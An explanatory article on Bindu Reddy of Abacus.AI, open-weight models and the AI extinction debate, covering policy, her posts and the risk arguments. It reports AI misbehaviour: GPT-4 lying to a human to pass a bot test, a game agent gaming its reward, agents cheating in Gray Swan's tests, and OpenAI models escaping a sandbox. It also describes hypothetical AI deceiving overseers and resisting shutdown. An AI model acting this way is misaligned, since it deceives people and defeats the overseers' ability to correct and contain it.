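# Bindu Reddy on AI "doomers" and existential risk

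## Who is Bindu Reddy, and what is the dispute about AI extinction?

Bindu Reddy is the chief executive and co-founder of Abacus.AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) and access to other firms' AI models. She posts to a large audience on X, where she promotes freely downloadable models and has a reputation for dismissing warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Researchers use the term "existential risk", or "x-risk", for the risk that an event kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction.

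Reddy explained her views to the interviewer Tom White in a piece that GeekWire ran as contributed content, without its newsroom's involvement. She said she "was initially sympathetic to AI safety concerns" but lost that sympathy when the predicted disasters did not happen, even as far stronger models became free to download. She worries instead that the United States will fall behind China. KDnuggets' *Bindu Reddy*, a sponsored profile from February 2026, describes a milder position, between dismissing AI risks and believing in doom, and lists deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic bias among the risks she recognises. Both pieces are promotional, so they are good evidence only of how she and her company present her views.

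### From Google Apps to Abacus.AI

Reddy has a B.Tech from the Indian Institute of Technology, Mumbai, and a master's degree from Dartmouth College, according to TWIML AI's biography *Bindu Reddy*. At Google she was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger. She also helped with the earliest planning of Google's social networks, Buzz and Google+. She left in 2008 because, as she put it in Business Insider India's *This ex-Googler wants to fix social media* (2017), Google "was not evolving to be a social company".

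Reddy then worked on social media products for about a decade. In 2010 she and her team launched MyLikes, which paired influencers with sponsors. Candid, an app for anonymous posting, followed in 2016. In *This App Founder Says Anonymous Comments Allow People to Be More Honest*, Ingram (2016) reported her complaint that nobody could say anything even slightly controversial on Facebook and Twitter without a backlash. She conceded that Candid removed more than 40% of what its users posted, and at times 70%, as trolling, spam or abuse. Her next product, released in March 2017, was Post Intelligence, an AI assistant that suggested topics and posting times and scored a post by how well it was likely to do with the user's followers. Uber bought the company that year. Well before the current argument about AI, therefore, Reddy had worked professionally on what makes posts spread.

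She was general manager for "AI verticals" at Amazon Web Services, where her group launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, which let businesses create their own deep-learning models. She left to start Reality Engines in March 2019. VentureBeat reported that her co-founders were Arvind Sundararajan, who had also co-founded Post Intelligence, and Siddartha Naidu, a co-creator of Google's BigQuery database. On July 14, 2020, the company, which then had 22 employees, changed its name to Abacus.AI and announced a $13 million funding round. The investors included former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). White puts the company's total funding since then at more than $90 million.

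### What the company sells, and what rules on open models would change

Abacus.AI's consumer product, ChatLLM, gives subscribers access to more than 100 models for $10 a month, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its agent product, DeepAgent, builds apps, runs workflows and does research from plain-language requests. Reddy told White that the system breaks a job into subtasks and sends each to the model that handles it best, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Abacus.AI. The company thus depends on models that other firms train, paying for some and downloading the rest.

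Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call them open source. Abacus.AI publishes its own, including an early one called Smaug-72B, which the company describes in its model card for *Smaug Agentic 2.8T* as the first open-source model to average above 80% on a widely watched leaderboard. On September 10, 2026, the company announced three more in a press release, *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026). All three are fine-tunes of Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3), meaning that Abacus.AI trained these finished models further on new examples.

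The motive was largely cost. *Introducing the Smaug Line*, the company's research note, describes the problem as the expense of agents that run in long loops, calling tools and rereading long contexts. The gains were uneven. On the agentic coding part of the LiveBench test, the DeepSeek-based model rose from 46.8 to 61.1, the Kimi-based one rose from 62.2 to 64.6, and the Qwen-based one fell from 61.4 to 60.8. Abacus.AI helped create LiveBench and ran many of the other comparisons itself.

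A fourth release, Smaug-Uncensored, is more directly relevant to safety. It is a version of the Qwen model without its refusals. The company's page *Open-Source Generative AI* reports that refusals fell from 45.2% to 2.3% on a test of harmless prompts that look risky. It also warns that the model "keeps no hard-line refusals" and that any public-facing product needs its own safety layer. Abacus.AI has no practical way to make people who download the model add one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers generally lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This is a large part of why people who worry about AI disagree with people who don't about open release.

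Strict rules on open-weight models could hurt the company by subjecting its Smaug releases to testing or licensing. It could also lose the cheap models it builds on if Washington restricted Chinese weights. US policy has so far been lenient toward open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models that exempts open ones. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, specified that the exemption covers open models from US companies. It is unclear whether a San Francisco company's fine-tune of a Chinese model would qualify. The administration had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage among the unknowns.

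Rules on closed models would affect Abacus.AI indirectly, because it resells some of the most capable ones. Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block releases it judged unsafe. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) cited a Reuters report that the bill would apply to the most capable models, and that the American companies with such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Khawam gives an example of what a sudden restriction can do. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in the world because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

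Reddy's support for open models therefore fits her company's interests, and those of much of the software industry. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Reddy's own arguments are about monopoly and competition with China. Opponents of AI rules often make a related charge of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to serve their own interests, for example by shutting out competitors. The closed laboratories have commercial interests too, so examining motives will not settle who is right about extinction.

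### The extinction argument

The person most closely associated with the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He came to it from the other side. A podcast episode, The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), traces the movement back to the Extropians, technological optimists of the 1980s and after, and describes how Yudkowsky turned from wanting AI sooner to believing that nobody could control it safely. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, the argument has four premises:

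1. AI may come to exceed humans at nearly every mental task.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
3. It would then have reason to resist correction.
4. Humans could not stop it.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It is usually expected to arise through self-improvement, in which AI systems that are good at AI research help build systems that are even better at it, and the cycle runs faster than people can follow. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

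The worry about goals is called the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives small-scale examples of failure. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win races, but it learned to circle for points without finishing. When researchers had GPT-4 get past a test meant to keep out bots, it recruited a human worker by claiming to be a person with impaired vision, though nobody had asked it to lie. MIRI's side adds that developers "grow" these systems more than they build them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and no engineer writes the goals down where another could check them.

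An AI system could resist correction without malice or a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if someone switches the system off or retrains it toward another goal. Staying in operation is therefore a useful subgoal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a superintelligence tasked with making paper clips. It diverts the world's resources to paper clips, and when people try to stop it, they become an obstacle. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, calls survival as a subgoal "the most dangerous scenario".

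The remaining claim, that humans would lose, depends on how much more capable the AI would be. A sufficiently capable system could deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and evade safeguards, and it would have good reason to behave well until it could probably resist them successfully. People might therefore get no recognisable warning and no second chance.

Stated with "may", as above, the first two premises are modest and many people accept them. Near-certainty requires a good deal more. If p₁ is the probability that AI comes to exceed humans, and each later p is the probability of the next step given the earlier ones, the chance that the whole chain holds is

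p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If every step has a 95% probability, the product is about 81%. At 80% it is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how people can accept the same outline and reach very different estimates. The result is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, which AI researchers, half in jest, call p(doom). Most p(doom) figures cover more than this product, since people also count other routes to disaster, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon.

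### Who the "doomers" are

By late 2023, "doomer" was a label for a faction. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, applied it to a Silicon Valley camp that fears AI will destroy the world. This loose camp includes Yudkowsky's circle, researchers inside the AI companies who think their own products may become lethal, and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of EA funds work on AI risk, but many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare and have no strong view on AI. The groups share much of their vocabulary, and some people belong to more than one.

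People who worry that AI could cause human extinction disagree about what to do. Soares told Kaste, for a 2025 NPR report, that he had spent about ten years trying to make AI go well and had given up. He rejects the phrase "AI safety" because he sees AI development as a car heading for a cliff, and "safety is for seat belts". He wants development to stop, while worried researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI keep building AI. At a Berkeley student AI safety club, Kaste met one member who was more worried about how much of students' thinking AI now does for them, and another who thought doom was possible but not the most likely outcome.

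The estimates vary just as widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) only that the figure is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. None of these people shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty. An objection that refutes his version of the argument may not rule out a 10% chance of extinction, which most people would still call an emergency.

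### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

The public dispute developed around two documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the first, an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and considered an AI takeover exceptionally improbable.

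Two months later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Amodei, Ibrahim and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The statement called for no specific action, so the heads of two leading laboratories could sign it and continue their work.

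Official interest then faded for a time. In July 2025 Brookings noted that governments had shifted their focus away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit. It approved of the shift, partly because it believed AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That view was soon outdated, and in September 2026 Axios listed the acceleration of AI research among the past year's "breathtaking leaps".

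The argument reached a mass audience that month, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Many readers took this for a blunder or fear-based marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios pointed out that influential people in the field had been giving similar odds for years. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean losing control of it permanently,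 and that "most people could die".

Politicians took up the issue of AI extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called colleagues to a briefing. In a November victory speech quoted by Nextgov, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked Silicon Valley's "titans" for digging bunkers while they warn that their own creation could end the human race.

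## What do Reddy's posts say about doomers, and in what style?

Dated copies of Reddy's posts are scarce outside X, and it is hard to find one that attacks doomers, effective altruists or Yudkowsky. The best evidence of her view of extinction warnings is still her interview with White, where she argued that the predicted disasters had not happened. She may also have posted claims about the forecasters themselves, such as their motives, competence or loyalty to a group, but nobody can fairly describe those claims without the posts.

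The copies show what Reddy posted around the time of the main events in the dispute, which of her posts reached the most people, and how she argues. Most come from SuperX, an analytics site for X accounts that reproduces her most popular posts with their times, likes and views. In 2026 it listed 192,376 followers and 17,589 posts for her. One more comes from *AI #11: In Search of a Moat*, an instalment of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI digest. The table pairs each event with the post from these copies that is closest to it in time.

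| Event | Nearest post | Subject of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement, March and May 2023 | May 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard seems "significantly better" than GPT-4 |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, then takes him back, November 2023 | Early October 2023 | Probability distributions in nature, and why they make machine learning possible |
| OpenAI safety leaders resign, May 2024 | Same week | Apple's apparent deal to have OpenAI power Siri |
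| California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047, September 2024 | October 2, 2024 | AI should replace doctors |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes out, September 2025 | September 19, 2025 | A new fee for skilled-worker visas |

The gaps in this record do not show that Reddy ignored these events. The Apple post, for example, appeared just before Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, whose job was to foresee and prevent long-term disaster from advanced AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team. Reddy may have written about this a few days later in a less popular post. The copies also stop in September 2025, so they cannot include any response to the slowdown calls of July to November 2026.

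### What reached the most people

None of 18 of Reddy's most popular posts on SuperX mentions doomers or extinction. Together they drew about 154 million views, 71% of them for three posts unrelated to AI. In those three, she complained about the hate Elon Musk was getting for his politics (October 2024, 51 million views), complained about CNN (November 2024, 31 million), and praised X as a "free speech public square" (June 2024, 26 million). In her most liked post, from March 2025 (264,000 likes), she joked that the AI industry had spent billions "just so we can get these beautiful cat videos".

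This suggests that attacks on doomers have not been among her most popular posts. The five posts with the most replies are also on other subjects (cat videos, Musk, skilled immigrants, the visa fee and AI art), though such attacks might be expected to do better in replies than in likes because they start arguments.

The sample is much weaker evidence of how often she raises the subject. It contains about one in a thousand of her posts, and SuperX chose them for popularity. Even if the sample were random, a figure just under 15% would be hard to rule out. If 15% of her 17,589 posts attacked doomers, that would be more than 2,600 posts, yet the chance of finding none among 18 would still be 0.85¹⁸, or about 5%. Views also don't measure influence on this question. A post that a few thousand AI developers read could matter more to the dispute than one about CNN that 31 million people scrolled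 past.

Reddy's posts use the word "fearmongering" once, when she accuses CNN of "fear mongering about Trump's cabinet picks or campaign promises", though people associate the word with her view of AI warnings.

### How the posts argue

Seventeen of the 18 posts are under 70 words, and SuperX's copy of the other is cut off partway through. Five are little more than captions to a funny picture or video, such as "Deep learning explained!" Nine contain an exclamation mark, and six contain emoji, usually laughing faces. Only three use capitals for emphasis, all about politics or immigration. Reddy's tone is usually calmer but just as certain when she writes about what AI can do.

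Some posts do give reasons. The clearest example, from October 2, 2024, begins "It would be great for humanity if AI replaced doctors ASAP". Reddy argues that doctors have to memorise a great deal, recall it poorly and often make mistakes, while AI is "far better" at these tasks. She adds that the system is "completely rigged to restrict supply". This second claim, that an established profession protects itself by keeping others out, resembles the charge of regulatory capture. She offers no study or figure for either claim, and none of the 18 posts links to a source.

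Her predictions tend to be sweeping and to have no deadline. On May 30, 2025, she wrote that "college will become obsolete", that blue-collar work will pay more than white-collar work, and that there will be 100 times more software than anyone needs. In July 2024 she predicted that museums would display AI art. Without a deadline, none of these predictions can visibly fail, yet her argument in the White interview depends on other people's predictions having failed.

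Reddy also judges products quickly. Her Bard post in *AI #11: In Search of a Moat* came after some "playing around" with the chatbot, and it hedges with "appears". Her Apple post begins with "apparently" but ends by stating the rumour as fact, with "The new Siri will be from OpenAI".

### What she expects from AI

Reddy clearly thinks AI is powerful enough to matter. On her X profile, she advertises Abacus.AI's product as "your AGI control center!" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. On December 25, 2024, she defended skilled immigration by warning that without it "there will be NO utopia, AGI, and AI-building-AI".

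Reddy lists AI that builds AI, the self-improvement that doomers fear, next to utopia as something America could miss out on. She therefore seems to accept much of the extinction argument's first premise, that AI may surpass humans. Her disagreement must be about whether such systems would have goals of their own that people could not correct. She does not address that in the posts, and a product name that implies control is not an argument that control will work.

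She does worry about some effects of AI. The May 2025 post opens with "We are not quite prepared for the change that is coming", and although she heads a software company, she predicts in it that software sold by subscription will lose value. Her worries are about jobs, education and business models in a world where people remain in charge.

### Her own alarms

Reddy can sound as alarmed as the doomers she disagrees with when the danger is a government restriction. On September 19, 2025, three days after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, she wrote that a $100,000 annual fee on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers, would "kill skilled US immigration". She predicted that the United States would lose its dominance in technology to India and China, and ended the post with "TIME TO PANIC". The post drew 1.3 million views. Reddy was repeating the administration's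 first description of the fee as annual, but the next day the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that it was a one-time charge on new petitions. Reddy had called for panic before the terms were clear, though the fee was still very large.

In March 2024, Reddy reportedly wrote that India "just kissed its future goodbye" by requiring approval for AI models. That wording is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the posts with timestamps. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) describes the rule, a March 1 advisory in which India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination.

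The advisory surprised the industry. Less than a year earlier, the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The Carnegie Endowment describes the advisory as requiring immediate compliance, while *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI* calls it nonbinding and says it covers only models that their developers consider unreliable or still in testing. Both descriptions may be fair, because the advisory had no law behind it but the ministry warned that one could follow if companies did not comply, according to MySmartPrice. On March 4 the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, posted on X that only large platforms, not startups, would need permission.

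The government withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism. By May 7, Nachiappan (2024) had cited the withdrawal in *India's Nimble AI Approach* as evidence that the government could adjust quickly. Reddy had good reason to object to a permission rule, particularly in the three days before the minister exempted startups. But the rule lasted about two months at most, too short a time to cost India its future. By September 2025, Reddy was naming India as one of the two countries about to overtake the United States.

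Her defenders could reply that the advisory did little damage because people complained loudly and early. That is a reasonable defence, and doomers can use it too. When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning later looks like a false alarm.

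## Do the arguments hold up, and what do safety researchers answer?

Reddy rarely attacks doomers, and few people have replied to her by name. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted her praise of Bard in 2023, and Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, have both argued at length against views like hers. But published replies to her on extinction are hard to find from either of them or from Yudkowsky. The replies below address the same claims as made by other people.

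Reddy has made two of the four claims herself. She told White that the predicted disasters had not happened, and she defends open models as a check on monopoly and a way to keep up with China. The charge that the warnings are self-serving is common among critics of doomers, but no dated post shows her making it. In her October 2024 post about replacing doctors, she came close to arguing that delay does harm, but she did not mention safety rules.

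### Whether the warnings are self-serving

The charge is usually regulatory capture. If a safety rule costs every developer the same amount in lawyers, tests and audits, a trillion-dollar company can easily afford it, but a startup may have to close. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Trump adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), Joe Lonsdale also warned that such rules could create an oligopoly, although he is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit from them. On the left, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

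Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* allows that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that people with other intentions exploit them. This argument is harder to answer than an accusation of fraud, because a sincere warning can still help a company that wants its rivals to need licenses.

The evidence counts against the accusation of fraud. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers seriously believe the warning, and that people in the field have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, when there was no chatbot market to protect. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Even Marcus, who thinks the extinction forecast is absurd, accepted in *No, Anderson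 Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon was well placed to report what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

MIRI takes donations, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a book out, so they have some financial interest in the debate. But neither man gains from rules that protect Anthropic, since they want Anthropic to stop as well.

Safety researchers have also attacked Anthropic, the company that supposedly benefits from their fears. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, organised another statement. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers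 to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. So not everyone signed out of fear of extinction, but the safety researchers' signatures are still difficult to explain as marketing for Anthropic.

A month earlier, someone had leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company seemed "roughly fine with compromise I would now find unacceptable". The episode supports both sides, since it shows that prominent worriers don't adopt Anthropic's position and that Anthropic drafts rules it would itself have to follow, as people who allege regulatory capture would expect.

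A bad motive is a reason to trust someone's word less, but it doesn't affect whether what they say is true. A company that sells flood insurance profits from flood warnings, but its profits don't affect whether the river rises. If the only evidence for AI risk were Amodei's opinion, his shares would be a good reason to discount it. When the evidence is an argument anyone can inspect or a test others can repeat, his shares don't matter. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) start out suspicious of the executives in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, but they also conclude that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic, even if the executives' reasons are self-serving.

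### SB 1047 and the power to publish

The case for open weights is fundamentally about power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience, so safety rules that centralise AI may create a worse danger than they remove. It proposes regulating high-risk uses and leaving models open, so that more people can find and counter threats. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the stakes as whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because only a downloaded model belongs to its user. It adds that open release makes it impossible to keep the model from criminals.

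California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, is a good test of the claim that safety rules crush open models, because its duties are on paper. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. A developer of a covered model would have had three sets of duties:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and write and follow a safety protocol.
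- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", take reasonable care to add safeguards, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
- Every year, it had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

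SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. One such fine-tune would use at least about a ninth of Abacus.AI's reported funding. In the essay *In Support of SB 1047*, the computer scientist Aaronson argued that the $100 million threshold addressed complaints about the bill's effect on startups, because it covered only companies like Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

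Investors disagreed. In an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, Anjney Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" and predicted that legal risk would crush open-source research in the United States. Yet Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it. That opposition counts against the claim that the bill served the largest companies, though they may still have wanted a gentler rule of their own. The Carnegie Endowment noted OpenAI's argument that the bill's national security concerns belonged with the federal government.

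Some fears about the bill were wrong. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, downloaded open-source models would not contain "an immutable kill switch", because the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

The worry about modified copies was better founded. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse dangerous requests, but it probably can't stop someone from downloading one and training the refusals away. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta might be held responsible for those altered versions, and that the only way to comply might be to not publish the weights. The bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing refusals costs far less. But it also required the developer's tests to cover "post-training modifications",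 including the removal of safeguards, so relying on that threshold would have been legally risky.

Mowshowitz replied, in a quote reported by Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He was accepting that small developers, though still free to modify any model they could get, might have had fewer strong American ones to modify. Whether that loss would have been justified depends on how dangerous the withheld model would have been, so the dispute about openness depends on the dispute about risk.

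Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for a different reason. Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill regulated models by size and cost without considering where people would use them, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention open models. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. The veto therefore gives opponents of safety rules little support. A law that met Newsom's objection might cover smaller models, and with them the startups that the $100 million threshold exempted. Mowshowitz answered that if companies are allowed to build unsafe systems, nobody will be able to enforce restrictions on their use.

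Newsom's point about cost looks stronger now than it did then. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Its release prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, denied in its own statement that it had ever sought a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Critics did not believe it. Techdirt wrote in the headline of *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

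Giving every model the same test favors closed models. A closed model can pass because its owner monitors users and blocks some of them, which the publisher of an open model can't do after release. Anthropic could reply that this difference is real and that a test should reflect it.

Restrictions on open models would also be hard to enforce, which gives Reddy's worry about China some merit. Tech Policy Press, which favours reviewing open models, quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Some people who fear AI also worry more about other risks. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous but ranks open models as the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident inside a leading laboratory, during tests of a new model.

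### Evidence for and against extinction

Reddy's argument from failed predictions has some force, because forecasters should lose credibility when their forecasts fail. But how much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on what the forecast was. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 10% probability to the view that AI will cause a catastrophe. If that view implied an 80% chance of disaster by now, a few years without one should cut the 10% to about 2%. If it implied only a 5% chance by now, because the danger comes with systems that can outmanoeuvre people, the same years should cut it to about 9.5%. Reddy's point counts heavily against anyone who expected disaster from the models of 2023, but very little against Yudkowsky, who expects the danger from superintelligence.

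Quiet years don't refute a theory that predicts nothing unusual until everyone is dead, but they can't support it either. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argued in 2024 that "public policy should react to known facts." Its author counted Hinton's opinion as evidence, but nowhere near enough, and promised to update if new evidence arrived. Doomers reply that an experiment that settled the question would also kill everyone. They can reasonably offer signs of the intermediate steps, such as systems that pursue something other than what they were told to, or that get out of confinement.

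Some of those signs have appeared. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Agents from all the major American developers sometimes pursue a result in ways their instructions forbid. This supports, in a small way, the premise that an AI's goals can differ from ours, but it is not evidence that the agents have lasting aims of their own or would resist being switched off.

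The differences between models matter as much as the overall cheating rate. One of the strongest models available cheated least, almost 80 times less often than the worst, so cheating does not necessarily increase with ability, and developers can apparently reduce it. An optimist may fairly take this as progress on alignment. A pessimist would answer that the low rate could also come from a model capable enough to detect when it is being tested. Gray Swan's percentages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

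OpenAI's experience is closer to the accident that antirez described. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training with no live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Fortune reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, during the summer before the pause.

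So a leading laboratory can lose containment of a model by accident. People also noticed, stopped the work and tightened the controls, which is the correction that proponents of the extinction argument expect to fail. Both facts concern systems that humans can still overpower, so they don't show whether a halt order would work on a system that had foreseen it. An escape is also not in itself evidence that a model wants to survive. The events of eleven days in September won't settle the philosophical disagreement, which is over how far to extrapolate.

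The best result for the sceptics concerns misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Using mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. People had warned for years that chatbots would give amateurs the skills to make a pathogen, and the trial directly tested a necessary step in doing so. The result should lower estimates of the danger from those models in untrained hands.

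However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect. It also did not test how much AI helps a trained biologist, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Nor does it bear on Yudkowsky's argument, which does not require any human to want a catastrophe. Sceptics often treat weak results on misuse as an answer to the fear of losing control of AI. People who worry about AI sometimes make the reverse mistake, treating an agent that cheats on a task as evidence that a plague is more likely.

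### The cost of delay

The last claim is that caution also leads to deaths. If AI will speed up medicine, patients it would have saved will die with each year of delay, and their deaths matter as much as deaths from any accident.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a one-year delay costs *L* lives, that the probability of an extinction-level catastrophe without the delay is *p*, and that the delay removes a fraction *r* of that risk. With *N* people alive, the delay is worth its cost in lives if

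p × r × N > L.

For illustration, suppose *N* is 8 billion, *L* is 10 million, and the delay removes 5% of the risk. None of these numbers is an estimate. The value of *L* is generous to AI, since it is about a sixth of annual deaths worldwide.

| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Expected lives saved by delay | Lives lost to delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 10 million | −9.6 million |
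| 1% | 4 million | 10 million | −6 million |
| 10% | 40 million | 10 million | +30 million |
| 50% | 200 million | 10 million | +190 million |

The delay breaks even if the risk is 2.5%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Shapira's 50%, given in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, are both well above that. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose the delay, and can do so without being callous or bought.

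Advocates of delay would add that the table leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and that counting them makes extinction far worse. Many people distrust that step, because with enough future lives in the sum, even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify stopping almost anything. The table also assumes that a delay would mean losing all the benefits of AI medicine for its duration, although hospitals could still use existing models during a pause on training stronger ones. SB 1047 would not have imposed a year's pause. Its tests and audits might have delayed a developer by weeks or months, which would make *L* correspondingly smaller.

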